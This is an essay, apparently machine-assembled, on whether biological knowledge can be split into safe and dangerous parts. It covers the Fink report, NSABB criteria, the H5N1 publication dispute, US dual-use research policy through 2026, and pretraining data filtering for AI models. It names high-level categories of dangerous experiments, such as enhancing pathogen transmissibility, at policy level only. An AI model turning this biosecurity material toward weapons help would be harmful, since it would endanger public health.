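# The argument that scientific understanding and weapons capability are inseparable

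## What the Fink report said and four things the claim can mean

Dual-use knowledge can be used for both good and harm. The term comes from arms control, where it refers to civilian technology that armies can also use, but much of the debate is now about the life sciences. A study of how a virus causes disease may help one reader design a vaccine and another design a weapon. Many scholars draw a strong conclusion from cases like this, known here as the inseparability claim, that nobody can separate scientific understanding from weapons capability.

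People who make this argument usually cite *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), from the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies. Most people call it the Fink report, after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee argued that peaceful biological knowledge is hard to separate from knowledge useful for weapons. But it also listed experiments that need watching, and anyone who cites the report for the first point has to account for that list.

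### The anthrax letters and the virus papers

In the weeks after September 11, 2001, someone sent anthrax through the US mail, killing five people. Government statements suggested that the most likely culprit was a microbiologist working in the United States. *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, an essay published five years later in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how the public came to see scientists as capable of both great good and great harm. After the attacks, National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for biodefence research rose from $25 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion a year later.

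Congress first tightened control of materials, passing two laws in 2001 and 2002 that restricted who could possess "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official list. Knowledge was harder to control, and three published papers on viruses brought that problem to public attention.

The first came from Australia in February 2001. Researchers who wanted to control wild mice had altered mousepox, a virus that does not endanger people, and unexpectedly found that it killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the paper could guide terrorists. The researchers had consulted colleagues before submitting it, and the journal's reviewers had raised no concern about misuse. In July 2002 another group reported in *Science* that it had made poliovirus artificially. Representative Dave Weldon introduced a House resolution criticising the publication and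 calling for a review of the rules for classifying federally funded research, but it did not pass. The Congressional Research Service (2003) named the poliovirus result among the publications that had increased concern about openness and national security. A third paper, also from 2002, compared the smallpox virus with the related virus used in the smallpox vaccine.

Fink's National Academies committee met between April 2002 and January 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*. The committee reviewed three papers. It saw little reason for alarm over the poliovirus paper, which had provoked a resolution in Congress, because virologists had known the general principle for two decades, the work was laborious, and the result gave a terrorist no technical advantage. It thought the other two papers carried more risk but defended the publication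 of both, partly because each alerted scientists to a danger they could then prepare for. The committee took the three cases as evidence that only people with scientific training can evaluate such work.

### Why the committee thought biology hard to sort

The argument in the report's first chapter begins with the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but permits research for peaceful and protective purposes. The treaty therefore classifies work by its purpose. That may be enough for a weapons factory, but the National Research Council committee argued that purpose is a poor guide in basic research, because a hostile government could create new weapons with the same techniques that scientists use to understand the processes of life for the sake of health. Research can also lead to harm even if it begins without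 a bad motive. The germ theory of disease led to better sanitation in the nineteenth century and to the deliberate development of disease as a weapon in the twentieth.

The committee also concluded that the science had spread too widely for any small group of countries to keep it within their borders. It counted well over 10,000 life-science journals worldwide and 491,620 peer-reviewed biomedical articles published in 2001, and noted that high school students were now doing genetic engineering experiments.

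The committee then compared pathogens with the material for nuclear bombs. Physicists around the world understand the principles of a nuclear warhead, but weapons remain rare largely because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to get. Most dangerous pathogens, by contrast, occur in nature, and ordinary laboratories own much of the equipment, so the committee called it "futile" to imagine restricting them the way nuclear materials are restricted. In 2000 the Senate passed a bill that cited a recommendation to guard pathogens as rigorously as nuclear materials, and the committee gave this as an example of people missing the difference.

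This comparison is directly about materials and only indirectly about knowledge. If nobody can lock up the pathogens, knowledge and skill are most of what remains to control. The committee softened the point later in the report. It wrote that some groups lack the expertise to isolate or grow dangerous organisms, so cheap and effective limits on access are still worth having.

The committee concluded from these premises that the contrast between a legitimate subject of research and one that a government might justifiably prohibit "cannot be made a priori, stated in categorical terms, nor confirmed by remote observation", a conclusion that later writers quote. It makes three claims. Nobody can draw the contrast before looking at the particular work, nobody can state it as a general rule about kinds of subject, and an outside inspector cannot check from a distance which side of it a laboratory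 is on. The third claim is about enforcing a treaty, and a person could accept it while believing, roughly as Fink's committee did, that scientists on the spot can tell the difference perfectly well.

### What it recommended all the same

Having denied that anyone could state the contrast in general terms, the committee proposed seven classes of "Experiments of Concern". Under its plan, informed scientists and doctors would review any experiment that would:

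1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen more transmissible;
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen infects;
6. enable a pathogen to evade diagnosis or detection;
7. enable the weaponization of a biological agent or toxin.

The National Academies committee based the procedure on existing bodies. Researchers would flag any of their own proposals that they thought fell into one of the seven classes. A local biosafety committee, one of about 400 registered with the NIH, would review these first and send difficult cases to a national body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which could approve a project, ask for changes, or recommend against doing it at all. For publication, the National Academies committee wanted only voluntary review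 by journals, with no government rules. It also proposed a national advisory board of scientists and security experts to revise the list of classes and advise on particular cases. The government set up such a board under a slightly different name, and it was fully operating by June 2005. Later US policy narrowed the scope to "dual-use research of concern."

Self-governance had precedents. After a conference at Asilomar in 1975, biologists worked under guidelines for genetic engineering, which the NIH relaxed as early fears faded. The committee's National Academies report also recounted how the US government tried in the 1980s to control academic papers on cryptography and settled for an informal custom by which many cryptographers send their work to the National Security Agency before publication. The leading cryptography journal, however, printed about 20 papers a year, compared with 6,000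 in the 11 journals of the American Society for Microbiology.

The list of seven categories does not contradict the committee's statement that nobody could state the contrast "in categorical terms", because the categories only identify projects that need a second look. Reviewers then weigh each project's benefits against its dangers, and no class is off limits in itself. The committee was "adamant" that nobody should read the list as defining a new kind of restricted information. It applied the list to microbes only, said that it would need widening over time, and insisted on judgement case by case. The National Research Council's own later summary, in *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007), is that such research should be carefully scrutinized but not prohibited. According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the committee chose self-regulation because clear boundaries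 could not be drawn, and it expected most of the studies in question to go ahead.

Still, a list of triggers does draw a line. The line is coarse and can be revised, but it is set in advance and leaves most of biology alone. In the third chapter of its report, the National Academies committee wrote that much research in the life sciences is of no interest to weapons programmes or terrorists. *National academy proposes scientists self police*, a news report in The Scientist at the time, instead reported the committee as noting that all new biotechnology discoveries have dual-use potential. The third chapter also gives figures from the American Society for Microbiology, whose journals had begun to screen papers for security risks. Of the 13,929 manuscripts the journals received in 2002, 313 (about 2 percent) dealt with select agents and went through special screening, and two of those went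 on to the full publications board.

I would not rely heavily on those numbers because, as the committee itself notes, the screen applied mainly to work on listed agents. A screen of that kind could easily miss the mousepox paper, which concerned a virus harmless to people.

### Four claims under one name

The claim that scientific understanding and weapons capability are inseparable can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

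| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap claim | Legitimate science also uses the knowledge that a weapon needs. | Weapons knowledge that no legitimate scientist uses |
| No-line claim | Nobody can state in advance a boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge that will stay valid. | A written rule that sorts cases correctly and goes on doing so as the science changes |
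| Derivation claim | Whoever has the general science can work out the dangerous part from it. | Capable people who know the general science and cannot get to the dangerous part |
| Shared-cost claim | Restricting the dangerous knowledge always harms legitimate science as well. | A single restriction that takes nothing from legitimate science |

The committee's own example shows that the overlap claim could be true even if the other three were false. A live vaccine contains a weakened form of a virus, and the National Research Council committee observed that many of the methods for developing such vaccines can also have offensive applications. If so, the overlap claim is true of those methods. But suppose a funding agency let vaccine development go ahead freely and reviewed any project likely to make a virus more dangerous. If this rule sorted projects correctly for decades, the no-line claim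 would be false. The derivation claim would be false if someone who had mastered vaccine development still didn't know how to turn it to offensive use, because that step depended on findings that only separate experiments could supply. And if vaccine makers had no use for those findings, a journal could withhold them without delaying any vaccine, so the shared-cost claim would be false. These situations may not be real, but because they are possible, the vaccine example can't settle whether the other three claims are true.

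The committee wrote only that "many" of the methods overlap, which leaves open whether the rest do. The overlap claim therefore does not imply the shared-cost claim. It would if legitimate science used every piece of knowledge that a weapon needs, because withholding any piece would then deprive some scientists of knowledge they use.

The committee came closer to asserting the no-line claim than any of the other three, at least where the line is meant to mark off forbidden work. It had good reason to worry about whether a line would stay valid, because an assessment based on how laborious the work is can go out of date quickly. The artificial poliovirus had taken three years to make, and the National Research Council noted in 2007 that a virus of similar size took two weeks the year after the poliovirus paper appeared.

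The National Academies committee never asserted the derivation claim in general. When it discussed trained personnel, it distinguished general microbiological know-how, which students learn in introductory courses, from knowledge of how to make a weapon. It came closest to the claim on mousepox, when it held that specialists could have predicted the increase in virulence from earlier publications. But it called the deaths of vaccinated mice somewhat surprising, so even in that case earlier publications did not make every result predictable.

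The committee argued emphatically that broad controls would hold back useful research. Treaty inspections strict enough to restrict basic research would, it said, severely restrict research in general, and vague categories of "sensitive" information would frighten scientists away from the biodefence work the country needed. But the committee's account of its seven classes of experiments does not support the claim that controls always hold back useful research. It wrote that some of those experiments could open the way to great damage "without significantly advancing our knowledge" in ways that would help defence or health. Withholding the results of such experiments would do little harm to medicine.

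### Why the question returned with AI

The dispute returned with AI because developers have to choose the text that a language model is trained on. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and papers. A developer who does not want the model to help with biological weapons can remove selected texts from the collection beforehand, which is called pretraining data filtering. The subject that the filter should remove is the forget domain, and the subjects that it should leave intact, such as general biology and medicine, are the retain domains. Fink's committee could hand each doubtful case to experts. A developer has far more documents than any panel could read, so software must keep or drop nearly all of them by criteria that people chose before training began,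 which is close to what the committee thought nobody could do well. Each of the four claims yields a prediction about filtering. If the overlap claim is right, many texts will belong to both the forget domain and a retain domain. If the no-line claim is right, the filter will misclassify texts or need constant revision. If the derivation claim is right, a capable model will infer the missing material from the biology left in its training data. If the shared-cost claim is right, filtering will reduce the model's knowledge of biology and medicine.

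## The case that biology cannot be divided into safe and dangerous knowledge

Defenders of the inseparability claim often start from history. In *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (2001), the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson wrote that "every major technology" had been exploited intensively for hostile as well as peaceful purposes. He listed six, including metallurgy, aviation and nuclear energy, and asked whether the same had to happen with biotechnology. He wrote the paper for the August 2000 conference of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with war and disarmament. In *Bioterror* (2002), he softened "every" to "virtually every". IPPR, a British think tank, quoted the passage in *Scientific change and the security environment* as the central question behind the US National Academies' reports. It cited a 2006 article by Ronald Atlas and Malcolm Dando for the term "dual-use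 dilemma", which much of this literature uses for the problem.

Meselson hoped that the answer to his question was no. He attributed the belief in inevitability to a US naval officer, Commander Steven Rose, and replied that armies had very rarely used disease as a weapon, although the technology had existed for decades. He thought that what happened next would depend mostly on the policies of the major powers. His warning is therefore about how people use a technology, and it could be true even if the hazardous part of biology were easy to identify.

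The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the biological one, draws the line by purpose. A toxic chemical held for peaceful use, in a type and quantity that fits that use, is not a chemical weapon. According to Meselson, this "general purpose criterion" keeps the treaties from hampering legitimate work and from going out of date as technology changes. A fixed list of banned substances could have both problems.

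### Four premises

The full argument has four premises, which different writers stress to different degrees:

1. Weapons research and legitimate research use the same methods and findings.
2. Whether knowledge does harm depends on the purpose of the person using it, and nobody can read that purpose off the text.
3. Later discoveries change what an earlier finding enables people to do.
4. The knowledge has already spread around the world.

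From these, defenders conclude that nobody can divide biology into a safe part and a dangerous part.

The best evidence for shared methods comes from research on defence. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) points out that anyone preparing defences against a biological agent has to understand how it causes disease, how it evades the immune system or resists antibiotics, and how it might spread. It describes this understanding as "exactly what would be required" to develop a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in biological weapons, prefers the word "multiuse" because civilian, defensive and offensive work all overlap. In a passage reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Discombobulation* (2009), he noted that civilian institutions now do more defensive research, while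 armed forces have become interested in biotechnology for energy, materials and medicine.

All this supports the overlap claim, and Koblentz claimed no more than that in calling the applications "distinct but overlapping". Miller and Selgelid's "exactly" is stronger, and taken literally it would imply the shared-cost claim too. But they list broad kinds of understanding, and a scientist who needs to know in general how bacteria resist antibiotics may not need every result on the subject. Epstein (2012) wrote more cautiously in *Preventing biological weapon development through the governance of life science research* that it is "inherently difficult" to control illicit applications without inhibiting legitimate ones, because both draw on the same science. He did not call it impossible, and he still wanted an oversight system that would anticipate and address reasonably foreseeable consequences.

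The premise about purpose is harder to rebut. Miller and Selgelid distinguish people who carry out research, or use it as intended, from "secondary users", who use the results for some other end. A study of how a pathogen travels through the air could help a country that expects an attack or one that is planning an attack. Knowing whether the work is military or civilian does not show whether its purpose is harmful either. In one of their examples, a drug company, acting for civilian purposes, releases a pathogen so that more people will buy its cure. They also describe Project Jefferson, a secret US biodefence project that *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001. Its purpose was defensive, but it involved producing a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax bacteria that would have been just as dangerous if an attacker had obtained it. The project was meant to reproduce results that Russian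 scientists had published in 1997.

A reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* (2018) adds that the older, arms-control sense of "dual-use" (civilian and military) does not always match the newer sense (good and evil). A highly lethal virus has obvious malign uses but makes a poor military weapon because nobody can control it after release, while a drug that treats post-traumatic stress is beneficial even if an army prescribes it.

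These cases support the claim that no line separates harmful texts from harmless ones, because the same text can be harmful in one reader's hands and useful in another's. They give much less support to the claim that no line can pick out the texts that would help a hostile reader most. How much a paper would help such a reader depends on what it contains and what the reader already knows, so two papers can differ enormously even when nothing in either indicates who will read it.

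The third premise is about time. In 2007 Miller and Selgelid expected that terrorists would before long be able to build a virus from its genetic sequence, without having to find it in nature or steal it from a secure laboratory. If so, a sequence that scientists published years earlier as a description becomes part of the means of making the virus, although nobody has changed a word of it. The two philosophers also added four possible categories to the Fink report's seven classes of experiments:

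- sequencing the genes of pathogens;
- synthesising pathogens;
- any experiment with smallpox;
- attempts to revive pathogens of the past.

The Fink committee's list was then only about three years old.

Other writers describe the same movement. Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Threats*, wrote that scientific advances keep adding to the biological agents, equipment and facilities that officials have to worry about. Nixdorff, Davison and colleagues likewise expected the range of agents that attackers might use to grow over the coming decades. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a 2002 report on bioterrorism, co-written by the weapons expert Raymond Zilinskas, described some key biotechnologies as three or four years away, but working scientists who reviewed the final text replied that they were already using some of them. These accounts are good evidence for the half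 of the no-line claim that says a boundary would not stay valid. They leave open whether someone could draw a good boundary for the present and revise it later.

The fourth premise concerns the spread of knowledge. Lawrence Kerr, a senior adviser at the US National Counterproliferation Center, put it bluntly to a panel in 2009: "In the life sciences, proliferation is over." *Dual use in biology and biomedicine* (Lentzos, 2015) lists trends that complicate control, including growing capacity in countries such as China and India, blogs and wikis that change how scientists share information, and amateur groups with access to laboratory hardware.

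However, the spread of knowledge does not by itself support any of the four claims. It shows that restricting knowledge that has already spread comes too late, not that safe and dangerous knowledge cannot be separated, and it does not apply to discoveries nobody has made yet. To support a broader conclusion, the premise needs the derivation claim, which holds that people who already have the general science can work out the rest.

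In physics, someone apparently did derive weapons knowledge from public sources. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article in which Howard Morland described the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Nicholas Evans, a philosopher who has studied the history of nuclear secrecy, describes the case in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). Morland had used no secret information, but the government argued that his article supplied a part missing from public knowledge. If that was right, he had worked it out from public sources, as the derivation claim predicts. This is only one case, though, and a favourable one, because several countries had already built hydrogen bombs and everyone knew that it could be done. A person trying to derive something new would not know in advance that it was possible.

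### The contrast with nuclear weapons

The Fink report contrasted pathogens with nuclear materials in a table, which Evans reprints. Nuclear weapons use only plutonium and highly enriched uranium, while more than 20 pathogens are suitable for biological warfare. Guards can count a stock of uranium, but pathogens reproduce, so an inventory of them proves little. Instruments can detect radiation from fissile material at a distance, but nobody can detect pathogens remotely. Weapons-grade stocks sit at a limited number of military sites, while many laboratories and companies keep pathogens for legitimate purposes. A second National Academies report, in 2006, agreed that the two fields differ too much for the same mix of policies.

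Without a control point like scarce plutonium, governments that want to prevent biological weapons depend much more on finding a workable line through knowledge.

Evans thinks the comparison uses the wrong nuclear materials. It sets the few substances that can power a nuclear explosion against all pathogens, most of which could never kill on the scale of Hiroshima. He proposes radioactive materials in general as the fairer match. Hospitals, builders and farmers use them, some ordinary products contain them, and a malicious person could poison people with them or scatter them with conventional explosives. Controls on these materials sometimes fail. In 1987 two men took a capsule of radioactive caesium from an abandoned hospital site in Goiânia, Brazil. In the United States a seventeen-year-old, David Hahn, gathered enough radioactive material from household goods to require a hazardous-waste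 clean-up.

The comparison with radioactive materials makes biology look less exceptional, but not safe. Evans expects controls on biological materials to become more expensive, and perhaps useless, as equipment gets cheaper and amateurs grow more skilled. He concludes that regulating objects or information "provides a barrier to access, but cannot be future-proof". Government controls on hospital caesium have only ever been a barrier of this kind, and few people would propose removing them.

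Evans's chapter also describes how, in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep secret their results on the nuclear chain reaction, which makes a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, on condition that others did the same, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. After the results appeared, the German military began to investigate a weapon. Evans draws the lesson that one person can break voluntary secrecy for everybody. The episode also suggests that a single result can be worth withholding even when the physics around it is already public, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the argument that general knowledge has already spread.

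The other episode is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricted information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Officials treated such information as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Legislators had defined the restricted categories in advance, and the law was still in force a quarter of a century later, when the government invoked it against *The Progressive*. The restrictions covered civilian power as well as bombs, and critics whom Evans cites complained that secrecy had stifled public debate about arms control. Nuclear history therefore does not support the idea that dual-use science is impossible to divide, though it suggests that dividing it can have serious drawbacks.

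### From "everything is dual-use" to "no useful line"

Kerr also told the 2009 panel that all life-science research is dual-use by nature. Even if so, a useful line could still be drawn according to how much a piece of research would help an attacker. The label "dual-use" cannot distinguish between pieces of research if it applies to all of them, but the help they would give an attacker varies by degree, and people often draw workable lines across differences of degree. Many legal systems, for example, set the age of adulthood at eighteen, although people mature gradually.

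A little arithmetic shows what the argument is missing. Suppose that for each paper someone could estimate *h*, the harm that publishing it would be expected to cause, and *b*, the benefit that science would lose if a journal withheld it. A rule withholds every paper whose *h* is above some threshold *t*, and running the rule costs *a*. If withholding a paper really prevents the harm, the rule is worth having when

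total *h* of the withheld papers > total *b* of the withheld papers + *a*.

This inequality can apply even if the values of *h* rise smoothly from zero, with no gap between safe papers and dangerous ones. Some mistakes then matter less, because two papers just either side of the threshold have almost the same expected harm, and confusing them hardly changes the harm prevented.

A defender of the no-line conclusion therefore needs a further premise:

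5. Any boundary that people could draw would cost legitimate science too much, or go out of date too soon, to be worth having.

There is a serious case that biology cannot be divided into safe and dangerous knowledge. The virologist Peter Palese wrote in 2012 that the more danger a pathogen poses, the more important it is to study it and share the results. If he is right, *b* tends to rise with *h*, and a rule that removes the most dangerous papers also removes many of the most valuable ones. A defender can also point out that revising a list of dangerous subjects does nothing about papers already in print. If a discovery in ten years' time makes today's harmless paper dangerous, the paper will already be in circulation when the rule changes. Scoring papers one at a time is also open to objection, since two papers may together enable something that neither does alone. These arguments are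 much better than the appeal to gradual change, because they identify ways a boundary could fail in practice.

The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012 gives some evidence on both halves of the premise. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had produced altered versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout (2014), in *From Cases to Capacity?*, recount what followed. In November 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, set up after the Fink report, reviewed the papers and recommended leaving out some details. The editor of *Science* said he would cut them only if the government had a written plan for giving the missing information to responsible scientists who needed it. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting supported full publication. The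 board then changed its mind and backed Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

One of the board's reasons fits Palese's argument closely. New evidence suggested that knowledge of specific mutations could improve surveillance for dangerous strains, so some of the hazardous detail was also useful. The experts on the board had also been unable to maintain the boundary for more than a few months, though this was a very hard case. But their other reason was that the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse, so they were not judging the same texts twice. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the second review had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits.

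According to Edwards and colleagues, only a handful of experiments were publicly known to have raised such concerns. In another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, the bioethicist David Resnik reports a survey answered by 155 biomedical journals. Almost 73 percent said that they had not reviewed any dual-use research in the previous five years, and about 6 percent said that they had some experience of it. Only 7.7 percent had a written policy. If those answers are accurate, a boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge would have little effect on most of biology. However, some of the editors had never heard the term "dual use", so they may have reviewed such research without recognizing it.

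Miller and Selgelid's work supports the overlap claim, but they do not conclude that no line can be drawn. They presume that biological research is permissible unless something special about it counts against it, and they use the Fink committee's list, with four additions of their own, to identify the special cases. That is a working boundary, though they expect to revise it. The fifth premise remains a claim about quantities that nobody in this debate has measured. Rappert (2007), in *The Dilemmas of Dual-use Research*, noted that the Fink report did not estimate the size of the danger or compare it with other threats. Without some estimate of *h*, neither side can show whether a boundary would do more harm than good.

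### Scholars who object to the word "dilemma"

Some critics think both sides are wrong to describe the problem as a dilemma. In the strict sense, a dilemma leaves a person stuck between two obligations, here to do good and to avoid harm. Edwards and colleagues argue that describing misuse of the life sciences this way makes it look unresolvable and perhaps ungovernable. They grant that the word is useful for teaching scientists about the issue, but think it a poor guide to policy.

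Edwards and colleagues object partly because scientists rarely experience dual-use dilemmas. They draw on Jim Whitman, a scholar of global governance, who asked in 2010 why such dilemmas were so rare when dual-use issues were so abundant. Whitman found that institutions weigh benefits and drawbacks in the ordinary way, and that many scientists do not notice the issue or regard it as someone else's job. The flu researchers fit this description. Fouchier had followed the Dutch rules and said afterwards that the work should have been done and published. Flu research was paused after the board's decision and the political row, and Edwards and colleagues attribute the pause largely to those events rather than to ethical doubts in the laboratory.

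They also argue that treating each experiment as a separate dilemma hides larger choices, such as whether anyone should fund a whole line of research. Alexander Kelle, a political scientist they cite, proposed five points at which to intervene, including the lead scientist and the research premises, with measures at each ranging from raising awareness to international agreements. This weakens the practical conclusion people often draw from inseparability, because even if nobody can sort finished papers well, a funder can still decline a project before it produces one. But choosing which projects to fund also draws a boundary, earlier and with less information, so the objections about cost and durability apply here too.

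Rappert, a sociologist whose chapter opens a book on biotechnology, security and the "search for limits", asks how particular research came to count as a threat. He treats dual-use research the way sociologists treat homelessness or road rage, as a problem that can gain or lose prominence while the underlying conditions stay the same. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes one such shift. Before September 2001 most proposals concerned physical control of pathogens, and the results of research became a policy question in their own right only afterwards. People then disagreed about which results mattered. Members of Congress protested about the artificial poliovirus, while Steven Block of Stanford University called the work "little more than a stunt". George Poste, who chaired a US Defense Department task force on bioterrorism, wanted to restrict public access to certain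 categories of data without forbidding any research.

Rappert's history shows that the limits people propose depend partly on what they have recently learned to fear, but that doesn't mean every limit is arbitrary. Block and the members of Congress disagreed about whether the paper would help anyone make a weapon, and one side can be right about that. Rappert deliberately sets such questions aside, so his analysis cannot show whether the hazard is concentrated in a small part of biology or spread throughout it.

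In a 2012 article, *Possibilities, Intentions and Threats*, the Dutch political scientist Koos van der Bruggen argued for redefining dual-use research to include the threat and the intentions of possible users as well as what the research makes possible. This definition accepts the premise that purpose lies in the user. It would also stop the label from covering all of biology, since a remote possibility of misuse would no longer be enough. But it is hard to apply, because although an intelligence agency may have evidence about a particular group's intentions, a journal editor has to decide now about everyone who will ever read the paper. Threats also change, so research that falls outside the definition this year could fall inside it later, after publication.

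## The case that a small dangerous part can be marked off

Security specialists who want a boundary rarely dispute that nearly all of biology may be dual-use. They argue that only a small part of it would add much to anyone's power to do mass harm, and that experts can identify that part well enough to act on it. If the harm is that concentrated and reviewers can find where it lies, a rule that withheld a few papers could prevent most of the harm that publication would cause, with little loss to science.

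The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) made the best-known attempt to identify the dangerous part. A working group of the board wrote *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern* (2006) to "delineate that subset" of biology whose results people could misapply on a scale that threatens national security. The board adopted a slightly revised version in 2007, and the US government later based its definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) on it.

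### What the advisory board's criterion leaves out

Under the 2007 criterion, reviewers judge research to be of concern if, "based on current understanding", it "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield a finding, product or technique that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or materiel. Each phrase narrows the much larger class of dual-use research.

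Almost any finding could contribute to a weapon through a long chain of later discoveries, but the phrase "reasonably anticipated" excludes findings whose misuse nobody could sensibly foresee. What reviewers can foresee may change during a project. The Australian mousepox researchers did not expect vaccinated mice to die, so a reviewer might have passed their proposal and then flagged the finished manuscript. A single check at the funding stage would miss such cases.

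The phrase "current understanding" makes the judgement specific to the time it is made. In the 2006 draft's notes, new and revived pathogens are of concern only if no treatment is widely available, if they could evade detection, or if nobody has immunity. A new drug could therefore take a pathogen out of the class, and a new technique could bring one in. By including the phrase, the board accepted half of the no-line claim, that a boundary will not stay valid, but it still held that experts could put the boundary in roughly the right place for now.

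The criterion is narrow mainly because of the words "directly misapplied". A textbook on immunology might help someone make a weapon, but only after a great deal of further research, so the criterion excludes it. Whether a result can be directly misapplied depends on how much work a hostile reader would still have to do, which varies with the reader. A government laboratory might quickly use a result that would be worthless to an amateur, and the criterion refers only to misuse "by others", without specifying who they are. The criterion also marks off a small subset only if the derivation claim is false. If anyone who knew general biology could easily work out the rest, general biology would itself be open to direct misuse, and the subset would cover the whole subject.

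The last restriction concerns how serious the harm would be. The 2006 draft required that the misuse be of "sufficient scope" to threaten national security, and a note on host populations referred to a broad impact. This excludes a finding that could help someone poison one person. The 2007 wording left this requirement mostly implicit in "a threat to public health." The government made it explicit in 2012 by requiring a significant threat with broad potential consequences.

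None of these phrases sets a numerical threshold, and experienced people apply such tests differently. Three biodefence professionals, each with more than 15 years' experience, judged whether 22 papers on viruses described dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread). They agreed that nine did and six did not. They therefore agreed on most of the papers, but split on the other seven, almost a third. An exercise like this probably includes more hard cases than a journal normally receives.

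### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 papers from Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams were the hardest test of the criterion. In late 2011, the board's members unanimously advised the journals at first to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. They explained in *Science* and *Nature* in January 2012 that they thought the possible harm was unusually large. The restriction they proposed was still very narrow, since it left influenza research and most of both papers in the open.

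For the plan to work, someone had to give the missing passages to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. No system for this existed, and participants at the World Health Organization's February meeting doubted that anyone could build one in time. The National Research Council had accepted in 2007 that some publications might need restricting, but said it was "not clear" who would decide or how, and this was still unclear when the first serious case arose.

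At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad, treating the text like sensitive equipment. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015.

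People who doubt that any dividing line can last see an expert panel that reversed itself within about four months. They can add that the dangerous details proved useful for surveillance, as the shared-cost claim predicts, and that trying to hide them made two technical papers famous.

Advocates of a boundary point out that very few people on either side denied that these papers needed special review; they disagreed about what to do with them. The board also approved one of two papers on the same subject unanimously and split over the other, which it could hardly have done if danger were spread evenly through the field. The original plan failed partly because nobody had a way to share the withheld passages, a practical problem that a government could solve in advance.

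The reversal is weaker evidence against the criterion than it first appears, because the board was judging revised versions of the papers. When it asked whether these versions enabled immediate misuse, it was essentially applying the criterion's own test of direct misapplication. The six votes against Fouchier's paper are more troubling because, after two rounds of review, a third of the voting members still disagreed with the rest about how to classify it. In a case this close, the criterion defined the question for reviewers but did not settle it. The dispute is good evidence that experts can pick out a very small number of papers for scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that they can agree on which passages to remove once the research is complete and the researchers want to publish.

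Some critics conclude that nobody should have done the work. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, describes humanised H5N1 viruses as something a biological weapons programme could produce. He was replying to W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, who had defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun* that August as essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson accepts that scientists must study dangerous natural viruses, but challenges his opponents to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from making a virus more dangerous. His challenge leaves out surveillance, the benefit that helped change the board's mind.

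### How the US category changed from 2012 to 2026

The US government issued its first DURC policy in March 2012, in the same week as the board's second vote. Officials had to review a federally funded project if it used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, was likely to produce one of seven listed effects, and met a version of the board's definition. A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such projects. In October 2014 the government also paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a new category for enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

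Reason (2025) reports critics' complaint that these policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. The government panel responsible for the 2017 category reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The low number could mean either that officials were not looking hard enough or that the dangerous class is tiny.

The 2024 policy combined the two approaches. It had one category for DURC, with many more pathogens and nine listed outcomes, and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the outcomes listed in the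 order resembled those in the earlier DURC policies. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which previous policies had not covered. The government missed its deadline for the replacement policy and approved it on 20 July 2026.

| Policy | Pathogens covered | Research covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven listed effects, if the work also met the DURC definition | Review and a plan to reduce risk |
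| 2017 | Any that might cause a pandemic after enhancement | Work expected to create, transfer or use them | Special review before funding |
| 2024 | A much longer list, plus pathogens with pandemic potential | Nine listed outcomes, or enhanced pandemic potential | Two levels of review |
| May 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease | Listed outcomes that could have significant consequences for society | Funding suspended |
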